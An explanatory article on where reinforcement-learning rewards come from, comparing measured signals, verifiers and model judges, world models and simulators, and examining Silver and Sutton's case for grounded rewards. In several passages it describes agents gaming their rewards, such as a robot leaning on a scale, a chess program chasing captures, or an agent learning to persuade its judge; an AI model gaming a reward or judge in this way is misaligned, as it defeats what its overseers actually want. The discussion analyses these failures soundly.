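# Grounded Rewards and Model-Judged Rewards for Agents That Learn from Experience

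## What does it mean for a reward to be grounded?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries something, receives a number called the reward that rates the attempt, and adjusts itself so that later attempts get higher rewards. In the field's early successes, the reward came from something easy to determine, such as the winner of a backgammon match or the score of a video game. Developers now also train agents on tasks with no built-in score, such as putting away dishes or filling in an online form, and they often have a second AI model judge each attempt and assign the reward.

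In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton distinguish two kinds of reward. In *prejudgement*, an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its consequences. A *grounded* reward comes from the environment, and Silver and Sutton argue that agents need such rewards to get far beyond what people already know. Applying this distinction to actual systems takes some care, because "grounded" can describe where an action's consequences come from or where the judgment of them comes from, and a reward can be grounded in one sense but not the other.

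### The learning loop

Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard picture in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives an observation of its situation and chooses an action; one step later it receives a reward and a new observation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes it. For the textbook's pick-and-place robot, the observation might be the latest joint angles and velocities, the action a voltage for each motor, and the reward +1 for every object the arm picks up and places, minus a small penalty for jerky motion. For an agent that operates a computer, the observation is typically a screenshot and the action a click or some typing. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu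 and colleagues (2026) describe the typical reward for such agents as +1 for completing the task and 0 at every earlier step, in attempts that run from 50 to 200 steps.

Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi}(\cdot \mid \mathcal{E})}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, \mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here τ is one attempt, a sequence of situations $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ lasting T steps. The policy acts in the environment $\mathcal{E}$, and the function $\mathcal{R}$ turns what happened into a reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this form to separate the source of an agent's experience from the signal that rates it.

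GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method, runs the policy several times on the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. It then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. The calculation is the same whether the reward came from a kitchen scale, a test program or a language model's opinion, and it can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. This is one reason the source of the reward matters. Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as external to the agent, even when the hardware is inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

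### What can supply a reward, and what can supply a world

The simplest reward is a measured signal, a quantity that an instrument or a program reads from the environment. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent sets the temperature and stirring rate of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria, and earns reward according to how fast the vat produces a useful chemical. A reward can also come from a *verifier*, which applies a fixed test to the outcome, such as unit tests for code, a proof checker, or a check on a game's internal state. Anyone can inspect the test, so a verifier is easier to audit than an opinion, but Hu and colleagues caution against assuming that such checks are complete or impossible to game.

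For the many tasks that have no fixed test, the reward can come from a model. A *reward model* is a neural network trained to output a score, often from pairs of outputs in which people marked the better one. It applies their standard to attempts that nobody has rated. A *judge* is a language model, or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), that reads a task description and a record of what the agent did, then gives a verdict that serves as the reward. ZeroGUI, a method for training agents that operate computers, gives a judge screenshots of the attempt but not the agent's own claim of success, and counts a success only if repeated queries all agree. Yang, Fu and colleagues report that this reduces false positives, which are failed attempts that a judge accepts as successes.

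A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what happens after an action, so it can stand in for the environment. It need not rate the outcomes it predicts. The sequences of actions and outcomes it generates are called imagined rollouts. Hu and colleagues use the name only for learned predictors, which excludes simulators whose rules programmers wrote by hand. Some world models generate video. Genie, for example, learned to produce interactive environments from unlabelled footage (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*). Others predict a compressed internal description of the situation. DreamerV3 does this and also predicts the reward (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

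### Two questions, nine combinations

In the formula above, $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are separate symbols, and a developer can replace either one and keep the other. The consequences of an action can come from the real environment, from a hand-written simulator or from a learned world model. The verdict can come from a measured signal, a verifier or a judge. (A reward model belongs with the judge, since both give a learned opinion.)

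Published systems fill much of this grid. The walker in Gym-MuJoCo, a set of simulated bodies that researchers use for testing, gets a reward for surviving and moving forward, minus a penalty for control effort. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this formula as a typical hand-made reward. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional video games, learned partly from scores that a Gemini model gave its play. In simulated search, a language model makes up the search engine's results, and a program compares the agent's final answer with a stored answer key.

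| Where the consequences come from | Measured signal | Verifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | A scale under the shelf registers the cup's weight | Unit tests run the agent's code | A vision-language model scores camera video of the robot and the cup |
| Hand-written simulator | The simulated walker earns reward for moving forward | A program checks that the simulated cup's coordinates lie on the shelf | A Gemini model scores SIMA 2's play in a video game |
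| Learned world model | DreamerV3 predicts the reward for each imagined step | A program checks an answer that the agent reached through simulated search | A vision-language model scores generated video of the robot and the cup |

Four of these cells describe the same task, in which a robot is told to put a cup on a shelf. If a scale under the shelf determines the reward, the reward depends on a physical event, not on anyone's opinion of it. The reward is still narrow, because the robot would also earn it by placing a stone of the right weight on the shelf, and might earn it by leaning its arm there.

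In a simulator, the check on the cup's coordinates is exact, even when the gripper hides the cup from view. The simulated consequences of an action are less certain, because programmers chose the equations for friction and contact, and a grasp that holds in simulation can slip in a kitchen. Coordinates also don't capture every property a task depends on. Gao and colleagues' running example is a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. They observe that a program can compute distance from the positions of objects, but cleanliness needs other evidence.

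A judge with camera video can at least look for stains. The video records what happened to a real cup and a real shelf, though only in part. Wu and colleagues define an observed video as a partial and lossy view of an underlying world. The gripper may close in front of the lens without holding anything, and the judge may accept the attempt. The verdict is then wrong about a fact that a person can check by looking at the shelf.

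If a world model generated the video, there is no physical scene to check it against. Wu and colleagues distinguish a video whose neighbouring frames fit together from one that depicts a consistent world, and a generator can produce the first without the second. The cup might pass smoothly through the edge of the shelf, or reappear from behind the gripper with a different handle. A judge that accepts such a clip may have described the frames correctly. In that case the error is in the frames, and the way to find it is to run the policy on a real robot.

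### Borderline cases

A proof checker's verdict is among the best-grounded rewards there are, even though nothing physical happens when it accepts a proof. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Silver and Sutton present this as learning from experience, and it fits the definitions because the agent writes a proof, the proving system processes it, and a fixed program decides whether to accept it. There is also no gap between simulation and reality, because a formal proof is a string of symbols wherever the checker runs. However, Yang, Fu and colleagues note that acceptance does not validate the translation of a theorem from ordinary language into the formal statement,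 and that a timeout does not refute anything.

Silver and Sutton give a materials simulator as an example of grounding, in which an agent searching for a stronger material might earn reward from simulated tensile strength or stiffness. This reward is grounded in the simulator because it measures the consequences of the agent's proposal there. How well it is grounded in the real metal depends on how well the simulator's equations describe the alloy. The case therefore belongs in the middle row and left-hand column of the table, which the word "grounded" alone does not convey.

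Silver and Sutton write that a user who eats a cake made from an agent's recipe and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, because the user is part of the agent's environment and the report measures what the recipe caused. Someone who rates the recipe before the cake is baked is prejudging it, even if the same person gives both ratings on the same five-point scale. The difference is whether the cake was made and eaten, not whether the rating comes from a person or a machine, or whether the evidence is objective or subjective. Silver and Sutton also count a user's report of fatigue after exercise or of pain from a headache as grounded.

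The cake test also applies to judges. A judge is prejudging if it rates the robot's written plan, but not if it rates camera video of the finished attempt, because the video shows the consequences. The judge may still misread them. If the video is generated, the judge is rating consequences that another model predicted, which is much closer to judging a cake by its recipe.

A reward predictor trained on real outcomes is harder to classify. DreamerV3 trains its world model on real experience, then improves its policy on imagined rollouts with predicted rewards. Those predicted rewards don't come from anything the agent caused, so by the strict definition they aren't grounded. But the predictor learned from measurements, whereas a reward model trained on people's preferences between written recipes learned only from prejudgements. Silver and Sutton welcome arrangements like DreamerV3's, where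 a world model predicts the consequences of actions, including reward, as long as further interaction keeps correcting the model's errors. The reward is then grounded indirectly, and the grounding becomes out of date if the corrections stop.

Rewards for software agents are easy to misclassify because an agent may run code, browse and call tools in a real environment and still receive a reward that ignores what its actions did there. According to Yang, Fu and colleagues, ReTool lets a language model call a Python interpreter while it reasons, but the main reward depends on whether the final answer matches a stored reference. In software repair, SWE-RL scores a patch by its similarity to a known good patch, while Kimi-Dev, in one stage of its training, runs the code and rewards the result. A working repair that looks nothing like the reference would score badly under SWE-RL's reward and well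 under Kimi-Dev's.

A grounded reward is not necessarily a good one. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to take them at the cost of losing the game. Captures are measurable events on the board, but the programmer wanted the program to win. Conversely, a model judge may rate every attempt correctly. Groundedness concerns the evidence behind a reward, and accuracy has to be checked separately.

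### Degrees of grounding

Most working systems do not fit into a single cell. *C-World* (2026), which builds practice environments for computer-using agents, takes some rewards from execution logs, such as whether every tool call had the correct format, and others from a majority vote of three language models on whether the agent completed the task. Silver and Sutton's proposal is also a mixture, because the measurements are grounded in the full sense but the choice among them is learned. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and select the signals that determine the reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", the reward would be some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. User feedback would adjust the network over time.

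Learned verdicts vary in how much outside evidence supports them. HIL-SERL, a method for training real robot arms, fits a classifier to examples of success and failure, and developers add examples where it errs. Gao and colleagues report a mean success rate of 100%, compared with 49.7% for a policy that only imitated demonstrations. People also corrected the robot during training, so the result does not isolate the classifier's contribution, but it shows that a learned verdict on real consequences can be good enough to train on. A general-purpose judge has no such examples from the task at hand. Some rewards use no outside evidence at all. Yang, Fu and colleagues describe one such method, TTRL, which samples many answers to a question from the policy itself, takes the most common one as correct, and rewards agreement with it. If most of the samples share a mistake, the policy is rewarded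 for making it.

World models differ similarly in how recently and how often they use real experience. Dreamer 4 learned long tasks in the game Minecraft from recorded data, so its imagined rollouts are limited by the recordings and the model's accuracy. DayDreamer kept collecting experience on a physical four-legged robot with its latest policy and updating the world model from it. Within an hour, the robot could right itself, stand and walk. MBPO, which Gao and colleagues also cover, starts its imagined rollouts from situations the agent really encountered and keeps them short, so prediction errors have few steps to build up.

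## Why do Silver and Sutton say that agents need grounded rewards?

Most of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Silver and Sutton wrote for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, is about data. They first argue that in mathematics, coding and science, AI developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human-made data that could improve a strong model. That data also lacks new theorems and inventions, because nobody has produced them yet. An agent that acts in an environment and learns from what happens makes its own data, and the data gets better as the agent does.

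The case for grounded rewards is a short passage within this larger one. It comes down to four claims:

1. Developers of language models usually get their rewards from people who rate an action, or pick the best of several, without seeing what it leads to.
2. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue, so the raters' judgement puts a ceiling on its performance.
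3. Signals that come from the environment itself impose no such ceiling.
4. The world contains enough of these signals to train agents with general abilities.

Silver and Sutton rely on examples, chiefly AlphaProof and the game-playing program AlphaZero, and on the history of science. They don't cite an experiment that measures the ceiling. They suggest that an agent trained to reason from the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things. An agent from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, one from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that can't do the same will only repeat what people already believe.

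### What a rater can recognise

The first claim describes common practice well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, people compare the model's answers and a reward model learns their preferences. The raters read the health advice, but they don't follow it for three months. Some ratings do reflect the consequences, though. A person who rates a joke already knows whether it made them laugh, which was its purpose. A person who rates an explanation can say whether it was clear, though not always whether it was true. Rating becomes prejudgement when an action's value depends on what happens after the score, as it does in the essay's own examples of a health agent's advice, a tutor's teaching and a proposed experiment.

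In their passage on rewards, Silver and Sutton write that prejudgement "usually" leads to a ceiling on the agent's performance, because the agent can't find strategies that the rater underappreciates. This is close to true by definition. They later make the stronger claim that agents trained in human-centred ways cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because people can often recognise a better answer that they could not have produced. For example, many students can follow a proof that they would never have found.

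A short calculation makes this more exact. Let V(a) be how good an action a really is, and let H(a) be the rater's score on the same scale. Suppose the rater is never wrong by more than ε. Let a* be the best action and â the action with the highest rating, which is the one that successful training would find. Then

$$V(\hat a)\;\ge\; H(\hat a)-\varepsilon\;\ge\; H(a^{*})-\varepsilon\;\ge\; V(a^{*})-2\varepsilon$$

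The middle inequality holds because â has the highest rating, and the outer two use the limit on the rater's error. If raters on a ten-point scale are never off by more than one point, the agent's chosen action is at most two points worse than the best possible action. This bound doesn't depend on what the raters could have done themselves.

The assumption about error is a weak point because it has to hold for every action the agent might try, including actions unlike any the raters have seen. Suppose a conventional exercise programme deserves a score of 7 and gets 7, while an unusual programme deserves 9 and gets 4. The agent will occasionally try the unusual programme, but each low score will make it less likely to do so again, until it recommends only the conventional one. With an error of five points, the bound guarantees nothing. Silver and Sutton are right about cases like this, which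 are more likely with radically new strategies than with familiar ones.

AlphaZero fits this reading. Silver and Sutton credit it with new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Strong players could therefore see the merit of ideas they had not found themselves, but they had the results of AlphaZero's games to go by. If they had scored its moves one at a time, before the games ended, they might well have marked down some of the best ones.

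### From human raters to model judges

Silver and Sutton write about human experts. Whether their argument also applies to a model acting as judge depends on what the model has learned and what information it is given.

A language model learns its standards largely from human writing, and often from human preferences as well, so it's likely to undervalue what those sources undervalue. A judge trained on the physics of 1725 would have marked down a relativistic answer. A frozen judge also makes much the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of attempt, whereas the errors of many human raters partly cancel when the raters don't share them. But a model has been trained on more text than any single rater has read, so it may recognise a technique from one field when it appears in another, where a specialist would see only an oddity. A model judge would still have a ceiling, though it may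 be higher than that of the particular people a company could hire.

What the judge sees matters more. A judge of written plans has to predict what a plan would cause, but a judge of finished attempts only has to perceive what happened. A judge that watches a robot put a cup on a shelf doesn't need to know which grasps work. The robot could use a grasp that every engineer would have advised against and still earn the full reward. So the argument applies with full force to judges of plans and proposals, and much less to judges of outcomes. For judges of outcomes, the trouble lies in tasks whose success doesn't show in the record, such as whether a bridge will last. (How much an agent can learn from such verdicts also depends on how much information they carry, which is a separate limit.)

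### What a measurement leaves out

One advantage of a measured signal over a rating is that nobody has to see a method's merit in advance. If an unusual way of teaching Spanish works, the students' exam results go up, whether or not any teacher expected it to.

Silver and Sutton propose exam results as the reward for an agent that helps people learn languages, but exam results reflect only what the exam tests. If a teaching method left students fluent in conversation but unpractised at written grammar questions, it would earn a low reward and the agent would abandon it, just as it would abandon a strategy that a human rater undervalued. The third claim is therefore too strong as it stands, because a grounded reward replaces the limit set by the rater's foresight with one set by the choice of measurement. The signals that Silver and Sutton list range from carbon dioxide levels and error rates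 to profit and "likes", and some of them are poor measures of anything a user wants. Their answer is a reward function that changes with user feedback, though Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this leaves the problem of the agent's motives unsolved.

The historical analogy has a similar gap. The physicists of 1725 would have rejected relativity, but they also could not have distinguished it from Newton's theory by experiment at the speeds and precision they could reach. A reward based on their measurements would have been the same for both theories. Some of the ways of thinking listed as outgrown are also still useful. Scientists gave up animism as an explanation of physical events, but engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, and physicists still use quantum mechanics. An agent that inherits the reasoning of its age therefore inherits some errors, but also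 many approximations that work.

### Does the world supply enough signals?

The fourth claim comes from *Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. As Silver and Sutton now summarise it, the paper's hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal may take many skills to achieve in a complex environment. For example, an agent rewarded only for a corner shop's profit would have to forecast demand, bargain with suppliers, understand employment law and get on with customers to do well over several years. Nobody would have to reward those abilities separately.

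This hypothesis doesn't favour grounded rewards over judged ones. A footnote in the 2025 essay says that the environments may include human interaction and that the rewards may rest on human feedback. On this hypothesis, an agent acquires a range of skills because the reward is hard to get in a rich environment, wherever the reward comes from. An agent that seeks a judge's approval might also acquire many skills, possibly including how to persuade the judge. The 2025 essay adds to the 2021 hypothesis a claim about which rewards will take an agent past human knowledge. It also moves away from the idea of a single signal, since Silver and Sutton accept that an agent that optimises one quantity doesn't look like an assistant that people can steer towards whatever they want.

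The world offers many kinds of signal, from heart rate to crop yields, but learning by trial and error also takes many trials, and AlphaProof's hundred million proofs would be hard to match. If a fitness agent has to wait a month to see whether its advice lowered a user's resting heart rate, a hundred million trials would take 8.3 million years with one user, or one year with 8.3 million users. Illness, weather and work also change a person's heart rate, so each trial gives only weak evidence about the advice. An agent that starts with good general knowledge would need far fewer trials, but that knowledge would come mostly from human data.

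Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay and mention it as a possible safety benefit, since real trials of a new drug can't finish overnight and the wait may slow AI self-improvement. But the delay also weakens the claim that there will be no shortage of rewards. To get around it, they propose a world model. Before a health agent suggests a local gym or a health podcast, its world model could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would respond. The agent could plan with those predictions and correct them as real measurements arrive. It would then learn more from each measurement, as long as the corrections are good.

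### Evidence from games and proofs

AlphaProof is the best example in the essay. It generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started with, and Silver and Sutton report that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. A proof checker can't find proofs of hard theorems, but it can check whether a given proof is valid, and that was enough for AlphaProof to learn from. A reward can therefore come from something much less able than the agent without putting a ceiling on what the agent learns, provided that its verdicts are right.

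AlphaProof is limited evidence for the wider claim. It started from human proofs, and its best-known result, a medal-standard score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came on problems whose solutions the organisers already had. The score shows that the method can produce great skill, but a system could reach it without going beyond human knowledge.

The Go programs give a more direct comparison between learning with and without human examples. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin are partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invests in Silver's new company. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they write that removing human games from training raised the program's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points higher can expect to score about ten times as much as their opponent. Other things also changed between the two versions,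 including the design of the neural network, so the whole gain can't be attributed to removing the human games. The gain is evidence that imitating people can hold a program back, which is a reason to want experience. It doesn't show how far a program could get on human ratings, because both versions learned from who won.

Games and formal proofs also share features that most work lacks. The rules say exactly what each move does, winning or proving the theorem is the whole goal, and a computer can easily run millions of attempts. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind did not cross from simulation, with its closed problems and precisely defined rewards, to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect language models to supply the missing breadth, now that agents can run code, operate computers and reason at length. Software falls in between, because a computer can check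 whether a program passes its tests, but rules cannot settle whether it does what the customer had in mind. For tasks further from code, the essay offers a forecast, which the success of AlphaZero and AlphaProof supports only indirectly.

### Simulators and the big world

In 2025 Silver and Sutton accepted both learned world models and a hand-built materials simulator. They said that experience should keep correcting the world models, but did not mention correcting the simulator. Since then each has helped found a company, and they have taken different positions on how far to trust an artificial world.

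Sutton left Keen Technologies, the game developer John Carmack's startup, in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed and quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". He explained his position on simulation in Sequoia's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. When Sonya Huang asked him about synthetic data, which AI companies generate to get past the limits of text on the internet, he answered, "That's just a big mistake."

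His reason is what he and Javed call the *big world hypothesis*: the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. Sutton thinks this is obvious, because the world contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge will therefore always be a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep learning to fit that approximation to the part of the world it is in. A program that generates synthetic data will also be smaller than the world it imitates. Sutton said the world is infinitely complex and "any simulation of it is microscopic". His examples of what a simulation would miss are the thoughts of the people interviewing him and the friction and wear in a robot's motors.

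Javed objects that human expertise is the bottleneck in making synthetic data. If a developer wants a drone to navigate by echolocation, somebody has to understand the problem well enough to decide what the data should contain. A drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for that expert. Huang replied that several self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulation and adjusted their systems afterwards, with good results. Javed accepted that simulation has value, but asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulators, compare them with real roads and repair them. He wants the agent to do that work, and told Sequoia that agents should learn from "simulators they make themselves".

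That is very close to the corrected world model of the 2025 essay. Sutton says that it hardly exists yet. In games and mathematics, he said, programmers know the model in advance, because they know how the pieces move and what each step does to a proof. He claimed that no system learns a model and then plans with it, but admitted that there was probably a counterexample. MuZero, from Silver's own work, is one, since it learned the model it used to plan its moves in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models whose abstractions the system has discovered for itself.

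Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more funding. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that it raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5 billion. In an announcement by the chipmaker NVIDIA, Silver says that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people know. The harder problem is "how to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves", which he says requires them to learn from experience.

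In that statement Silver doesn't say where the experience will take place, but his partners and investors are more specific. NVIDIA writes of models that learn "through simulation and experience". Huang and Lin describe an agent that has no pre-training and learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". Several people Silver has hired have also worked on simulated worlds. According to Kahn, three of them worked on AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and one of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, also worked on teams of agents that played capture the flag in three-dimensional virtual worlds. This suggests that simulation will be central, but it doesn't show how much of the agents' experience will be simulated or how Ineffable would check what they learn against the real world.

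Silver's company, Ineffable, is stricter than Sutton about human data. In a joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026), it promises a system that discovers knowledge and skills "without relying on human data" and is expected to rediscover even language. Sutton told Sequoia that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, and Javed had no objection to pre-training as long as the system keeps learning afterwards. By that standard, AlphaProof's human proofs were a reasonable start, but Ineffable's plan would rule them out. Sutton is stricter about artificial worlds. The plan that Silver's backers describe resembles the simulation-based research that, according to the 2025 essay, had great successes but never reached open-ended problems. However, the plan has a broader aim and presumably much richer worlds.

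Under such a plan, an artificial world could probably go on teaching an agent for a long time, despite the big world hypothesis. The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaZero kept finding new strategies in them. A simulation full of learning agents would be more complex than any one of those agents, so the hypothesis would hold inside it as well. Sutton's objection is stronger about whether the lessons are true outside that world. Formal proofs would still be valid, but a grasp that a robot learned in simulation might fail. Agents in a simulated society might invent a language, but nothing in their world would make it English. Silver and Sutton therefore differ little over mathematics and a good deal over robots and dealings with people, at least until somebody shows how lessons from an artificial world can carry over to the real one.

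Sutton was talking about data, but his reasoning also applies to judges. A frozen judge is a fixed approximation of what counts as success, and it is much smaller than the world the agent acts in. If a simulator needs constant correction for that reason, a judge needs it too.

### Is instruction a kind of experience?

Many researchers doubt that models have so little left to learn from language. The Decoder notes that some people at Google DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, believe that large language models can still improve a great deal. Alfred Lin raised a related objection with Sutton in the Sequoia interview. He said that the human brain has hardly changed in 10,000 years, but people have accumulated 10,000 years of knowledge, which pupils learn much faster at school than by trial and error. Rocket engineers also have to think a launch through before they attempt it.

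Earlier in the interview, Sutton had rejected Huang's claim that all of school is supervised learning, in which a learner trains on correct answers. He argued that a teacher can say that the capital of France is Paris but can't say which muscle movements will produce the word. Javed added that he would make a different sound even if he copied Sutton's mouth and tongue movements exactly. But neither man disputed Lin's point. Sutton replied that having prior knowledge and gaining new knowledge should not be treated as opposed, and Javed said that exposure to human culture should be part of an agent's experience. Silver and Sutton had written in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

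If a teacher's explanation is part of experience, then experience includes more than reward, which matters for the conclusion that agents need grounded rewards. A reward is one number, but an observation can hold much more, such as an error message that names the line of code that failed or a teacher's explanation of why an answer was wrong. Silver and Sutton count any means of adapting to experience as reinforcement learning, including a model that adjusts to feedback in its context while its weights stay the same. So an agent could have grounded observations without a grounded reward. For example, it might run real experiments in a laboratory, read the instruments, and get its reward from a judge that reads its report.

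Human scientists get their observations from experiments, but their salaries and reputations depend largely on colleagues who judge their papers. So the history of physics that Silver and Sutton recount is good evidence that a learner needs contact with the world, but much weaker evidence that its reward must come from the world.

Silver and Sutton could reply that training changes the agent's behavior to raise its reward. If the judge gives low scores to reports of surprising results, training will make the agent less likely to report such results and to run the experiments that produce them, even if its instruments show them clearly every time. Scientists can also stop publishing what referees dislike, but other laboratories may repeat the experiment and change the referees' minds, which can't happen with a frozen judge.

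## What can an agent learn from a judge alone, and where does it stop improving?

A frozen judge contains a fixed amount of information about a task, and collecting more verdicts from it doesn't add to that amount. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to put an upper limit on what a model can learn about a task from a given signal. Agents can still improve a great deal without new information, and they often stop improving for more ordinary reasons, such as a judge that gives every attempt the same score.

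### Counting what a judge can add

Information theory measures uncertainty by the number of yes-or-no questions needed to remove it. Suppose an agent faces four buttons, one of which opens a door, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Two questions always settle the matter: is it one of the left two, and then, is it the left one of the remaining pair? The uncertainty, or *entropy*, is therefore 2 bits. For a quantity X whose values have probabilities p(x), the general formula is

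$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. If X is the correct button and Z is the hint "one of the left two", 1 bit remains, so the hint carries 1 bit of information. Conditional mutual information, written I(X;S|Z), is the information S adds about X for someone who already knows Z, so it is zero if S only repeats the hint.

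In the analysis by Li and colleagues, X is the truth about the task and $Z_t$ is the state of the model after t rounds of training. In a closed loop, the model generates its own training data from $Z_t$ and random sampling, then trains on that data to reach $Z_{t+1}$. Nothing else about the task comes in, so $Z_{t+1}$ can't contain anything about X that $Z_t$ lacked, and $I(X;Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)=0$. The information that the two states hold jointly about X can be added up in either order:

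$$I(X;Z_t) + I(X;Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t) = I(X;Z_{t+1}) + I(X;Z_t\mid Z_{t+1})$$

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

A loop that uses only its own output can keep or lose information about the task, but it can't gain any. Random sampling doesn't help, because the randomness is unrelated to the task.

An outside signal S changes the result. Li and colleagues count a signal as outside if the model's current state doesn't determine it, which covers a proof checker, an environment and a frozen judge. The new state then depends on $Z_t$ and S together, and the same reasoning gives

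$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The added term is whatever the signal reveals about the task that the model doesn't already know.

This bound applies to one round, but a frozen judge also limits the total information gained over any number of rounds. If J is all the information in the judge, then every later state of the policy depends only on its first state $Z_0$, J and random sampling, so the total gain is at most $I(X;J\mid Z_0)$.

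### The door with four buttons

Suppose the agent at the door has no information about which of the four buttons opens it, and a frozen judge can only narrow the answer to the left two. The judge accepts every press of a left button and rejects every press of a right one. Training on these verdicts teaches the agent to press only left buttons, which raises its chance of opening the door on the first press from 25% to 50%. The agent then stops improving, because it has learned the 1 bit of information the judge had about the correct button.

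The agent can get the other bit from one real press. If it presses the leftmost button and the door opens, that button is the right one. If the door stays shut, the right one is its neighbour. Without the judge, an agent that tried the buttons in turn would need 2.25 presses on average to be certain, since it would need one press a quarter of the time, two a quarter of the time and three half the time. The judge therefore reduces the amount of real experience the agent needs but doesn't eliminate it.

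The missing bit has to come from the door, but it can reach the agent through a judge. If the judge scores outcomes instead of plans, using video of the real door, its verdicts depend on what the door did, so its prior knowledge no longer limits what the agent can learn. If a world model generated the video, the agent can learn only information already in the judge and the world model. A world model with no data from this door is as likely to show it opening for the wrong button as for the right one.

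### Information is not ability

The rules of chess determine which moves are best in every position, since a large enough computer could follow every line of play to the end. Someone who has just learned the rules therefore has all the information about which moves are good, but may still play badly. Mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to turn that knowledge into skill. A loop can do this work without gaining information, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself under rules it had from the start.

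In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) considers an agent in a closed system, where an outside observer can assess the agent's performance but can't send anything in. He argues that the agent can master any desired ability if its feedback is informative and agrees with what the observer wants, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing power. In his example, the system contains a proof checker, a list of theorems and conjectures, and a store for intermediate results that the agent invents. The agent earns +1 for each new verified proof of a listed statement. Over time it might build up enough intermediate results to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician has done. It would have gained no information about mathematics, because the proof would follow from axioms that were in the system from the beginning.

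Schaul appears to disagree with Li and colleagues about closed systems because they draw the boundary in different places. Schaul puts the proof checker inside the system, while Li and colleagues treat it as an outside signal because it stays the same as the model changes. They agree that the danger lies in feedback that isn't tied to anything fixed. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct an agent's behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own earlier outputs, and it accepted fewer and fewer of a fixed set of responses until it rejected nearly all of them.

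Li and colleagues' inequality limits information, which does not imply their claim that performance in a closed loop gets worse. A model can get better at using what it knows even while it loses some of it. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both improvement and decline in one run of R-Zero, a method in which a questioner model writes mathematics problems and a solver model answers each one several times. As in TTRL, the solver earns reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. The run started from a language model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and lasted 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out problems rose until round 4, levelled off, and began to decline at round 9.

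Wang and colleagues also found a warning sign that a loop may soon stop improving. After each round, they trained a small language model on the text the loop had produced, then measured how much harder the next round's text was for it to predict. By round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, the difference had fallen to zero, which means the new text resembled the old. A small difference suggests that a loop has little left to teach, but a large one doesn't show that the model is learning anything correct, because nonsense is also hard to predict.

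### When judging is easier than doing

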